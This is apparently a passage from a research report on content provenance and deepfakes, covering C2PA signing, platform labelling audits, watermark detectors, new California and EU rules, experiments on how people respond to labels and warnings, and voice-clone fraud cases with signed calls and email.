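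C2PA replies that its system is opt-in and that its designers aimed to meet privacy requirements and take human rights into account. Gregory worked on its "harms modelling", a study of how the standard could hurt people. The standard does not require a photographer's name or location. These protections are real, but signing becomes less voluntary if editors and platforms start to distrust unsigned pictures, a risk that NSA and its partners warned about. Someone filming an abusive police force may then have to either sign the footage and risk their safety or leave it unsigned and risk not being believed.

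Apple tries to spare photographers this choice, arguing that it "should not be necessary to forgo anonymity in order to prove image authenticity" (quoted in Schneier 2026, *Apple's Verified Photography System*). Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, and Apple promises that outsiders can't tell whether two images came from the same phone. Schneier, a security expert, writes that the system can verify that several images came from the same iPhone, which contradicts Apple's paper, at least as far as outsiders are concerned. Apple's servers presumably keep some kind of link between images, since they can revoke all those from one sensor.

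The anonymity therefore depends on Apple's cloud, which the developers quoted by InfoQ objected to. Apple says Private Cloud Compute is auditable and that nobody, including Apple, can see the pictures it processes. A photographer in a country whose government has power over Apple might still prefer a system that doesn't rely on any company's servers. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, gives the company credit for letting people trust a picture without knowing who made it.

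Anonymity also limits what a signature can prove. A shared Apple signature shows that an iPhone took the picture, but not that the picture came from the BBC or the Indian defence ministry. Organisations that people impersonate need signatures that name them, but a witness to a massacre usually needs an anonymous one, so a single default setting is unlikely to suit both.

### What platforms do with marked files

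The Washington Post tested eight social media platforms for *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025). The newspaper made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that the file had a manifest naming OpenAI and generative AI, and posted it to each platform with the default settings.

Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real. Its notice, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to open. All eight platforms removed the manifest, so people who downloaded the video could not check its origin.

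One video can't establish how often a platform labels AI content. It is better evidence that platforms remove manifests, because all eight did so and each probably processes most uploads in the same way. The Post did not upload a signed photograph, but software that deletes the manifest from an AI video would probably delete it from a news agency's video too. People looking at an unsigned clip on these platforms therefore couldn't tell whether the publisher had failed to sign it or the platform had removed the signature.

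The same month, Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, reported a much larger test. Over three weeks, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 percent. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with the tool inside its app.

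Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Platforms may therefore have recognised some of the files they left unlabelled and chosen not to inform viewers.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and found that every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, explained many of the remaining failures by comparing the marks each generator writes with those each platform reads.

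| Platform | AI posts labelled, March 2026 | Whose content it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of OpenAI's and Google's, none of Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | about 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | about a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Some of Meta's |

LinkedIn's 67 percent comes from recognising every image from two of the three companies, including OpenAI, and none from the third, Meta. Pinterest reached the same percentage with a different pair. The chance that an AI image is labelled therefore depends on which company's generator made it, and is not two in three for every image. Someone who relied on LinkedIn's labels would misjudge all of Meta's images.

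The labelling failures come mostly from incompatible software. OpenAI and Google write the AI disclosure into a C2PA manifest, but they use different versions of the specification, and Pinterest can read only OpenAI's simpler one. Meta writes the disclosure into an ordinary metadata field that IPTC defined years ago for press photographs. Apparently, Instagram reads only that field and LinkedIn doesn't read it. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, so membership is poor evidence that a company uses the standard in its products. Indicator also found that whether a post was labelled could depend on the device used to upload it.

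IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of mark, which would probably raise these percentages quickly. But the ordinary field is unsigned, and anyone can edit it. If someone altered the field on a genuine photograph, a platform that trusts the field could label the photograph as AI. A cautious platform could treat an unsigned disclosure as a reason to look more closely, and use definite wording only for signed ones.

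All these tests measured the easiest case. The testers weren't trying to hide anything, and they used well-known generators whose makers had promised to mark their output. The percentages are therefore little guide to what happens when someone chooses a generator in order to deceive. The testers also posted only AI content, so the results don't show how often platforms wrongly label genuine pictures.

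### Whether generators recognise their own output

AI companies increasingly offer public tools, often called detectors, that look for their own watermarks and manifests. Finding a mark the company itself inserted should be much easier than inferring AI origin from statistical traces.

In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS examined thirteen companies with enough users to fall under California's new law. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney, the voice company ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno. Seven appeared to have no public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from the company's own generator.

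Perfection is a strict standard, since a tool that missed one image would fail just as one that missed half would. The census also took place within weeks of the legal deadline. Even so, most of the companies with a tool missed something, despite controlling both the generator and the checker, an advantage no independent detector has.

Gaps in the tools help to explain this. The European Broadcasting Union reviewed several of them (EBU, 2026). OpenAI's tool accepts images and audio but not video, and it can't be expected to recognise pictures from before the company adopted watermarks and manifests. Heavy compression or editing can defeat Google's SynthID. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal. In July, Reuters found that Meta's tool missed some of the company's images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that its watermark should survive common edits, although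 heavy cropping could remove it.

A person who sees a suspicious picture usually doesn't know which generator to suspect, and may have to try several companies' tools. Even if every tool gives a negative result, the picture could still come from a generator that adds no mark or whose company offers no tool. A single checker that could read all the major marks would save people much of this work, and OpenAI has said it wants to support verification across companies.

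Classifiers don't need marks to detect synthetic content. In summer 2026, Nvidia introduced a classifier for newsrooms called Synthetic Video Detector, which looks for statistical traces in each frame and is meant to work on video from many generators. The EBU had mixed results with the demonstration version, broadly in line with published tests of video detectors.

### What the law requires

Until 2026 companies mostly marked and labelled AI content voluntarily. The EU and California have now made parts of this compulsory.

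| Date | Who has to act | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | AI generators in California | Put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, and offer a free public checking tool |
| 2 December 2026 | AI providers in the EU | Make AI-generated content detectable |
| 1 January 2027 | Large online platforms in California | Detect provenance data in files and show it to users |
| 1 January 2027 | Websites that offer AI systems in California | Stop knowingly offering systems that don't add the hidden mark |
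| 1 January 2028 | Makers of cameras and recorders sold in California | Let users include provenance data in what they record, by default |

The California dates come from *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The hidden mark must identify the content and give the date and the AI system's name and version. The law does not cover text.

The EU's AI Act leaves companies more freedom in how they comply. According to Indicator, the Act's new rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, and every provider offering products in the EU had until 2 December to make its content detectable in some way. The 82 signatories to the relevant part of a voluntary code of practice also agreed to build a detector. To comply with the Act, OpenAI began extending its provenance work to text in the EU in October.

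California changed its law eight weeks after it took effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000, enacted on 30 September, removed the threshold of one million monthly users. Any company or person who makes a generator that is publicly accessible in California may now have to comply. The bill also rewrote the rules on checking tools. The version before the legislature in August replaced the "AI detection tool" with a "disclosure verification tool", which is a more accurate name.

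It is too early to know how strictly California will enforce these rules. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day of a violation counts separately. If the state treated a missing tool as one violation a day, a company that went a full year without the tool would owe about $1.8 million, very little for a company the size of Google. Counting each unmarked image as a violation would make the law much harder to ignore. Only the attorney general and other public authorities can sue under the law, so a person harmed by an unlabelled fake can't use it directly.

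The duty on platforms is likely to matter most in the short term, because the audits found that platforms ignored many of the marks generators had written. LinkedIn could label Meta's images by reading one more metadata field. The law may push platforms to label content much as browser makers pushed websites to adopt HTTPS, by setting a date after which failing to do so has consequences.

The duty on camera makers will take longer to have an effect. People keep cameras and phones for years, so most new photographs will probably still lack signatures well after January 2028. Apple's reference mode is off by default, so Apple may have to change it or add another feature to comply. Signing by default would also weaken C2PA's reply that its system is opt-in, because many people never change default settings. Manufacturers could reduce the danger by leaving out names and locations unless the user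 adds them.

### Generators that mark nothing

Laws and audits of this kind mostly reach companies that run a generator on their own servers. But anyone can download many capable models and run them privately. The developer may have included a watermark, but whoever runs the software can remove the marking step. Even companies that mark their output have left gaps. In October 2025, The Washington Post reported that the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible logo nor a manifest.

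To address part of this problem, California's original law requires a company that licenses its generator to make the licensee keep the hidden mark, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. From January 2027, websites may not knowingly offer generators that don't add the mark. These rules should make unmarked generators harder to find and reduce casual misuse, but copies that people have already downloaded can keep running even after a licence is revoked.

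Better labelling by commercial generators could also push determined deceivers towards models that don't mark their output. Viewers and platforms still depend on classifiers, fact-checkers and signed originals to judge unmarked output.

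## Experiments on how people respond to credentials, labels and warnings

A signature, a label or a detector's flag protects people only if they notice it, understand it and change their minds accordingly. In experiments, labels and warnings usually change what people believe, but only modestly, and they often make people doubt genuine content too.

### What people can tell without help

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers. According to Ceartas, a company blog, the papers covered 86,155 participants, whose overall accuracy was 55 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The literature search for the preprint, titled *As good as chance*, ended in October 2024, so the average describes older fakes.

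How well people identify current AI-generated images depends heavily on which images researchers chose. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately chose difficult Midjourney images, and 165 users got 54 percent right. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) used ordinary portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people were right about 85 percent of the time on portraits from those two generators. Accuracy fell from 88.5 percent among people in their twenties to 71.8 percent among people in their fifties.

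People find video harder to judge. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) showed 87 people 18 real and 18 AI-made clips, and the participants classified 60 percent of them correctly. Reviewers in the crisis-video test by Liang and colleagues also judged clips by eye. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) repeated a 2021 voice test with newer fakes.

| Material | Genuine items judged correctly | AI items judged correctly | Average of the two |
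|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 86% | 85% | 85% |
| Video animated from a still image (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 64% | 79% | 72% |
| Video made from a text prompt (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 64% | 43% | 54% |
| Crisis video, open-source generators (Liang and colleagues) | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Crisis video, closed-source generators (Liang and colleagues) | 72% | 53% | 62% |
| Voices (*Eroding Trust in Real Speech*) | 64% | 71% | 68% |

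The third column can mislead without the share of real clips that people called AI. The viewers who caught 43 percent of text-prompted videos did slightly better than guessing, because they called only 36 percent of real clips AI. In the crisis test, reviewers caught 41 percent of clips from Seedance 2.0, the hardest generator to detect, and wrongly flagged 28 percent of real clips. The average for closed-source generators is about the same as the 63 percent that the best general AI model scored in that test.

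The voice results are more worrying for genuine content. After 2021, accuracy on real recordings fell from 72.7 to 64.1 percent, while accuracy on fakes hardly changed, going from 72.9 to 71.2 percent. People seem to have become more suspicious of all voice recordings.

An impersonator also needs the voice to sound like a particular person. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 percent of the time, and recognised a voice as AI only about 60 percent of the time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that people may do better with the voice of a partner or close friend. But knowing the speaker slightly may not be enough. In a study cited in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*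 (2026), participants who knew a professor's voice recognised its clone as a clone in only 37 percent of cases.

People estimate their average ability fairly well, but they overestimate how they compare with others. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked 973 American adults to judge 18 silent clips each, half of them from Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants expected to get 62 percent right and got 62.5 percent, but they overestimated their rank among other people by an average of 12.8 percentile points. Those who were too certain about individual clips were also more willing to share them, but this is a correlation, so reducing people's certainty might not reduce their sharing.

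### Credentials on honest and dishonest posts

Feng, Ritchie and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on signed provenance, reported in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023). They built a mock Twitter feed and recruited 595 people in the US and UK. Participants rated nine real posts, then rated them again with a C2PA-style panel that showed who had signed each item and how it had changed. For about half of the participants, some panels had an "incomplete" or "invalid" status. The table gives the average change in this group's ratings on five-point scales. An honest post here is one whose picture or video shows what the accompanying claim says.

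| Status of the credentials | Trust in honest posts | Belief in honest claims | Trust in deceptive posts | Belief in deceptive claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | +0.19 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.45 | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −1.24 | −0.68 | −0.57 |

In feeds where every credential panel was normal, trust in honest posts rose by only 0.05, which could be due to chance. Problems with the credentials had a much larger effect, and an "invalid" status lowered trust in honest posts more than in deceptive ones.

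Participants rated everything twice, which may have encouraged some to change their answers. But Feng and colleagues could also compare people who saw the same post with different statuses. For one genuine news article, trust fell 1.13 points more with the "invalid" version than with the normal one. For another, it fell 0.48 points more with the "incomplete" version. These results come from very few posts, so the exact size of the effects may differ for other material.

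Many participants confused the reliability of the record with that of the picture. One suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with something like "unreliable source". But files from honest sources also lose or outlive their credentials, as the Arizona election image did, so an incomplete record is not a good sign of an unreliable source unless such records come mainly from forgers. Feng and colleagues tried 18 versions of the indicator, with different icons and names, and found no significant difference between them, so better wording alone may not solve the problem.

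Credentials were most useful for doctored pictures that combined several originals. For these, the credentials panel showed the originals, and belief in the false claims fell by 0.82 to 0.92 points. However, the researchers wrote the records in the panel themselves, based on accounts of each picture from the fact-checking site Snopes, and a forger would have no reason to leave such a record in the file.

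Newer evidence on how to display Content Credentials is scarce, and Young and colleagues ask C2PA to base its display rules on user research. The closest recent experiment tested ordinary photo credits. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image, with or without a credit or label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter barely differed between the groups. Many participants misremembered the photo's origin, and many thought the real one was synthetic. A correct credit can't help readers who don't take it in. People who believed they had seen an AI image were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the photograph was authentic. The experiment didn't randomize these beliefs, so people who already distrusted the outlet may have been quicker to suspect AI.

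### The wording of AI labels

There is more research on labels for synthetic content. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments in late 2023 with a total of 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one post with a misleading AI image, either unlabelled or with one of several labels, and later rated the claim the image implied. The researchers reported the effects in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much people's answers vary.

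| Label | Change in belief |
|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | −0.14 SD |
| "False" | −0.23 SD |
| "Manipulated" | −0.27 SD |
| Generated with AI and could mislead people | −0.34 SD |

(The last row comes from the second experiment and the others from the first.)

These effects are small. If answers follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 SD moves someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and a drop of 0.34 SD to about its 37th. The plain AI label also had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

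The stronger labels require a fact-checker's judgment, because neither a watermark nor a detector can show that a post is misleading. A platform that labels posts automatically can therefore justify only the plain wording, which had the smallest effect in the first experiment.

Wittenberg and colleagues tested only misleading images, so every loss of belief was an improvement, but the same reaction to true content does harm. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, tested headlines on 4,976 people in the US and UK. The label lowered perceived accuracy whether the headline was true or false, and whether a person or a machine had written it. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, with 11,044 participants, found the same problem with political news posts. Labels made people doubt that the AI images were authentic,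 as intended, but also doubt true claims that the images accompanied.

The Debrief describes a smaller experiment, with over 400 participants, in which AI labels on posts about science made misinformation seem more credible and correct information seem less credible. The larger studies don't show that labels make misinformation more credible, so that result may be specific to science posts or due to chance.

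### Whether unlabelled fakes gain credit

The implied truth effect is the tendency to believe unlabelled items more when other items have warnings. Someone who sees "false" on a few headlines may assume that a fact-checker has approved the rest. Pennycook and colleagues found this effect with news headlines in 2020. AI labels could easily have the same effect, since platforms miss much of the AI content that users upload and leave it unlabelled.

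Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, ran an experiment in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Participants saw 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI images, and judged whether the event shown in each had happened. Two of the three groups saw a label on three of the AI images, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.27 SD, or 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The labels' wording made no measurable difference, perhaps because the text under "Misleading" also mentioned AI. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057 SD, or 0.019 points, about a fifth of the drop for labelled images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that unlabelled content seemed more authentic when other content had labels.

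The effect therefore seems real but small, and part of it may be welcome, since it includes greater belief in real photographs. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, belief rose by 0.024 for real photographs and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images. Only the first increase was statistically significant, and the sample was too small to establish whether the two increases differ.

A rough calculation shows when partial labelling would backfire. Suppose each labelled AI image loses 0.09 of belief and each unlabelled one gains 0.019. If platforms label a share *c* of AI images, the average change is

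−0.09*c* + 0.019(1 − *c*)

This is negative when *c* is above about 17 percent, meaning that people then believe AI images less overall. Most platforms in Indicator's March 2026 audit were well above that, but Instagram, at 14 percent, was slightly below. The calculation probably overstates the harm of low coverage, because people who rarely see a label have less reason to draw conclusions from its absence. It also treats all AI images alike, although the most damaging ones may be those whose makers avoided marking them.

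Pennycook and colleagues found that adding a "verified" label to true headlines removed the implied truth effect. Signing could provide such a label for genuine photographs. But the label could also make people more distrustful of unsigned photographs, a risk that NSA and its partners warned about.

### Influence after disclosure

People may believe a label saying that AI made something without finding the content less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some messages had an AI label, some had a label naming a human author, and some had none. According to the 2025 preprint, the messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and 94.6 percent of those who saw a label believed it. But the labels had no significant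 effect on how much the messages persuaded people, how accurate people thought they were, or whether people intended to share them.

A study with a sample of this size could have missed a small effect. The result still makes sense, because an argument about a policy doesn't depend on who wrote it the way a confession depends on who made it, so readers who found the argument convincing had no obvious reason to change their minds.

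A deepfake confession is no evidence of guilt if the person never said the words. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, that tested whether people reason this way. In the first two, participants watched a fictional official, apparently filmed in secret, admit to taking a bribe. The second experiment compared a deepfake with a real recording of an actor, and varied the warning shown before the video. Participants then rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

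| Video | No warning | Warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Real recording | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |

A control group, for whom background noise hid the incriminating words, averaged −0.29. The specific warning therefore removed about 63 percent of the deepfake's influence. Some participants may not have believed the warning, but this explains only part of the remaining influence. Among those who saw a warning and said the video was fake, the average was still 0.43, and 45 percent relied on the video to conclude that the official was guilty. The groups were small (34 to 48 people each), so the percentages are imprecise. The third experiment, about a vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating meat, gave a similar result.

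Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a problem with the fictional setting. Participants knew that the official did not exist, so they may have treated the confession as part of the story, much as film audiences accept that a character committed a murder.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used larger samples, with 1,250 British participants in each of two experiments. In a deepfake video, a witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A control group read about the crash but saw no video. The warning accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in guilt ratings in the first experiment and 6 percent in the second (partial η², which leaves out variation due to the other factors tested). Even so, warned participants thought the politician guiltier than the control group did. About half of the deepfake's effect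 remained even after adding a voiceover that described the witness as a convicted fraudster. The setting was again fictional, but Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports a study in which fact-checks also failed to undo all the damage deepfakes did to politicians.

These results show a limit of both strategies, because even a perfect detector or signature check can only establish where something came from. If many viewers accept that a video is fake and still hold it against the person in it, greater accuracy won't remove that harm. Preventing people from seeing the fake would do more, and a platform can use either a detector or a signature check to do that if it acts before the video spreads.

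Spearing and colleagues suggest that people keep relying on a false accusation after a warning because the warning leaves a gap in their account of what happened. Signing may have an advantage here, since a signed original could fill that gap with what the person really said. Viewers of the fake video of the Indian minister, for example, could have watched the actual Diwali greeting. None of these experiments tested this, and a wholly invented event has no original.

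Warnings also affect how people judge genuine videos. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, falsely calling the real recording a deepfake lowered the average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.29. In the third, the drop was smaller and could have been due to chance. General warnings are a poor substitute for specific ones. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, researchers told participants that at least one of five videos was a deepfake. Only 21.6 percent picked out the single fake, and nearly half identified more than one video as fake.

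### The liar's dividend

A politician caught in a real scandal can exploit people's doubts by calling the evidence fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) measured the benefit to the politician in five survey experiments with over 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal, and some then read a statement from the politician dismissing the story as misinformation.

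Falsely calling a scandal fake helped politicians when people had read about the scandal. In one experiment described in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, 44 percent of participants opposed supporting the politician after reading the story, compared with 32 to 34 percent after the false denial. The denial also reduced opposition among members of the other party. Williamson's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability* reports that calling the story fake also worked better than apologising or staying silent.

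Schiff and colleagues found that the denial had no benefit in most cases when participants saw the scandal on video. Participants evidently still trusted what they saw. That may have changed, because the study came out in February 2024, before Sora 2 and Veo 3 existed. Listeners' declining trust in real voices and the effect of false warnings on people's responses to a real confession both suggest that denials of video evidence could work better now. Repeating the video experiments would be very useful.

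Signing is better suited than detection to rebutting a false cry of "fake", as Young and colleagues argue. For a signature to settle the argument, though, several conditions have to hold:

- Someone signed the recording when they made it, or at least before the dispute began.
- The signed file still exists and passes the check.
- The audience trusts the signer. A signature from the politician's opponent would prove little, while one from a camera would help only if people believed that the camera signs nothing but its own pictures.
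- The dispute is about whether someone altered the recording, not about whether the scene was staged or taken out of context.

Secret recordings of scandals will often not meet the first condition, and a whistleblower may not want to hand over a file that could identify the camera. Investigators then need detection and ordinary reporting. The denial also worked best against written reports, where there may be no recording to check.

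Even when a signature convinces experts that a video is genuine, it may not persuade the public. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, normal credentials raised trust in honest posts by at most 0.19 points. One of Schiff and colleagues' experiments was more encouraging, because a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain. A fact-checker who explains the signature in plain words may therefore achieve more than an icon beside the video.

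### From a survey to a real feed

Most of these studies direct people's attention to something they would normally scroll past. Spearing and colleagues displayed their warning alone for at least five seconds, and noted that real warnings are easier to miss. Feng and colleagues introduced the credentials panel with pictures before people used it, and a couple of participants said they would not have noticed it otherwise. The same labels and credentials would therefore probably have smaller effects on a phone than in these studies.

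Many detection tests also differ from daily life because half the items are fake and participants know to expect fakes. If only 1 percent of the voices people heard were clones, and they rejected voices at the rates in the table, about 98 percent of the voices they rejected would be genuine. Most of a detector's flags can be wrong for the same reason. Listeners would probably be less suspicious in daily life, but they would then also catch fewer clones.

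Surveys mostly record what people say they would share, which may differ from what they do. They also leave out much of what people use to judge a post. Pawelczyk and colleagues, for example, hid account names and like counts to isolate the label's effect. In a real feed, a friend's recommendation or a familiar news outlet could easily matter more than the label.

A ten-minute survey cannot show how people respond to credentials after months of exposure. They might learn what credentials mean, or stop noticing them, as many have with cookie notices. Participants in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* got better at spotting fake voices over successive rounds, but they were practising a task, so the result may not apply to everyday exposure. Platforms could test long-term effects by showing a label to a random half of their users and comparing what the two halves share over several months.

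## Case reports of impersonation by cloned voice and video

Fact-checkers can spend days examining a video that stays up on social media, but a fraudster who imitates a chief executive usually deals with one employee in private and has to fool that person only until the money is sent. In the two best-documented such frauds, the victims' employers discovered the deception through ordinary checks after they had paid.

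### Four cases from 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, a Hong Kong employee of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer. The message invited the employee to a video conference about confidential transactions, Construction Management reports. The other people on the call looked and sounded like colleagues, but the police told Hong Kong Free Press (2024) that all of them were fakes. The employee was suspicious at first, according to Fortune (2024), but put the doubts aside and sent HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in 15 transfers. The fraud was discovered when the employee checked with head office in Britain. Arup began its inquiries about a week after the first contact.

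In mid-June 2025, somebody posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name "marco.rubio@state.gov". CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows* reports that the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them. The impostor was probably after information or access to accounts, according to KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. The State Department discovered the attempts and warned all embassies and consulates on 3 July (Fortune, 2025).

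A larger fraud hit Fideuram, the private bank of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, in February 2026. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) retells the events from an investigation by the newspaper Corriere della Sera. Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message, apparently from Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an international deal. Then a caller who sounded like a senior lawyer the chairman knew personally offered to act as intermediary. Emails that seemed to come from the lawyer's firm supplied the account details, and the chairman asked the finance director to send the money.

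Fideuram sent €95 million, mainly to China and Hong Kong. It soon noticed irregularities in the transfers and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) reports that about €53 million was recovered and about €36 million is still missing, which leaves some €6 million unexplained.

US prosecutors describe almost the same pattern in the Justice Department's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). They accuse three men of taking about $129 million from companies, between July 2024 and February 2026 according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026). In the alleged scheme, an employee would receive an email about a confidential deal from someone posing as the chief executive, then a phone or video call in which AI imitated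 the executive's voice and sometimes face. The caller would refer the employee to a member of the group posing as a lawyer at a major firm, who would give the bank details. The three men are awaiting extradition, and *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) reports that lawyers for one of them deny the charges. The published accounts of the indictment do not explain how the companies found out.

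### What signing or detection could have done

| Case | What somebody could have signed | When a detector could have run | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arup | The opening message | During the call, or in the next few days if the employee had recorded it | Asking head office before paying |
| Rubio | The texts and voicemails | Any time before the recipient replied | Asking the State Department through a known contact |
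| Fideuram | The WhatsApp message and the emails | During the phone call | Calling Intesa's chief executive on a known number |
| US indictment | The emails | During the calls | Calling the real chief executive on a known number |

The victims had no reason to expect a signature in any of these cases, because executives and ministers don't normally sign their voicemails or WhatsApp messages with a certificate that names them. A missing signature would therefore not have helped the recipients recognize the impersonation.

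The Rubio voicemails suited both authentication and detection best, because recipients could keep the recordings and examine them. Signal also authenticates the account that sends a message, using encryption keys that belong to that account. The recipients could therefore be fairly sure that all the messages came from one account, but the encryption gave them no evidence of who had opened that account.

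At Fideuram, a signature could even have helped the fraud. The chairman had already been deceived when he sent the finance director the instruction. If the bank had required him to sign it, the signature would have been valid, because the instruction really did come from him.

### Why a live call is hard to sign

A C2PA manifest contains a hash of a finished file, but a call has no finished file until it ends, and by then the victim may have agreed to pay. Software can instead sign a stream in short segments. However, calling services compress audio and video, lower the quality on poor connections and lose some data on the way. The listener rarely receives exactly what the caller's device sent, so a signature made on the device would often fail even when the call is genuine.

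Even an intact signature would show only which device recorded the sound. A microphone records a cloned voice played through a loudspeaker as readily as it records a person speaking, just as a signing camera can photograph a screen.

Calls are better suited to the method browsers use for websites, which is to check who is at the other end when the connection opens and then encrypt everything sent over it. A company can do something similar by requiring staff to log in to meetings with their work accounts and clearly marking everyone else as a guest. An impostor posing as Arup's chief financial officer would then have needed access to the officer's account. This protection fails if somebody steals the account, much as a signature fails if somebody steals the key, and it does not help with calls from outside the company.

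### Signed caller numbers

Phone networks already sign some calls under a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN. The caller's phone company attaches a signature to the number that the call displays, and the recipient's phone company checks it. According to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the purpose is to let companies identify illegally faked caller numbers before the calls reach their customers.

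The signature includes one of three grades. An A means the phone company knows the customer and has established that the customer may use the number. A B means the company knows the customer but hasn't established their right to use the number. A C means little more than that the call entered the network through that company.

Fewer than half of American calls may arrive with a signature. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* puts the share at 44.5 percent, based on calls received by phone companies that use TransNexus products. The company's *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* reports almost the same share, with 30.1 percent of all calls graded A. TransNexus suspects that many calls lose their signatures on older parts of the network, since the standards work only on internet-based networks.

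TNS, which sells call-screening services, reported in mid-2026 that about 85 percent of the traffic between the top seven US carriers was signed, compared with around 20 percent for smaller carriers. The smaller carriers' share was 17.5 percent in 2025, according to GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report*, so it is growing slowly. Because fraudsters can choose their carrier, the average overstates how well the system protects against those who want to avoid it.

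Unwanted calls also arrive with valid signatures. TransNexus ranks phone companies by the share of their signed calls that it identifies as automated calls, or robocalls. In February 2026, the ten worst companies gave most of their calls an A, the top grade, and TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2026* found that such companies gave an A to almost all their calls. Some of these companies may give the grade without checking. But a robocaller can also rent a number honestly, and then the A is correct even though the call is unwanted. TNS warns that even calls with strong authentication can be impersonations.

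The FCC is considering a remedy for careless providers similar to the one used for careless certificate authorities on the web. Its May proposal, *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), would raise the standards for each grade and cut off providers that enable illegal calls. If the FCC adopts and enforces it, an A grade should become better evidence that the caller has a right to the number, though it still won't show whose voice is on the line.

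Caller signing would have made little difference in the four cases. The Rubio impostor used Signal, the approach to Fideuram began on WhatsApp, and Arup's employee joined a video conference. Phone companies don't sign communications on any of these channels. Signing is most useful when a fraudster tries to display a number the victim already knows, such as a bank's.

### Signed email

Email has a comparable system with three parts. The owner of a domain, such as a law firm, publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail (SPF). The sending server signs each message with a key belonging to the domain (DKIM). DMARC links these checks to the sender address the reader sees and lets the owner ask other mail services to reject messages that fail.

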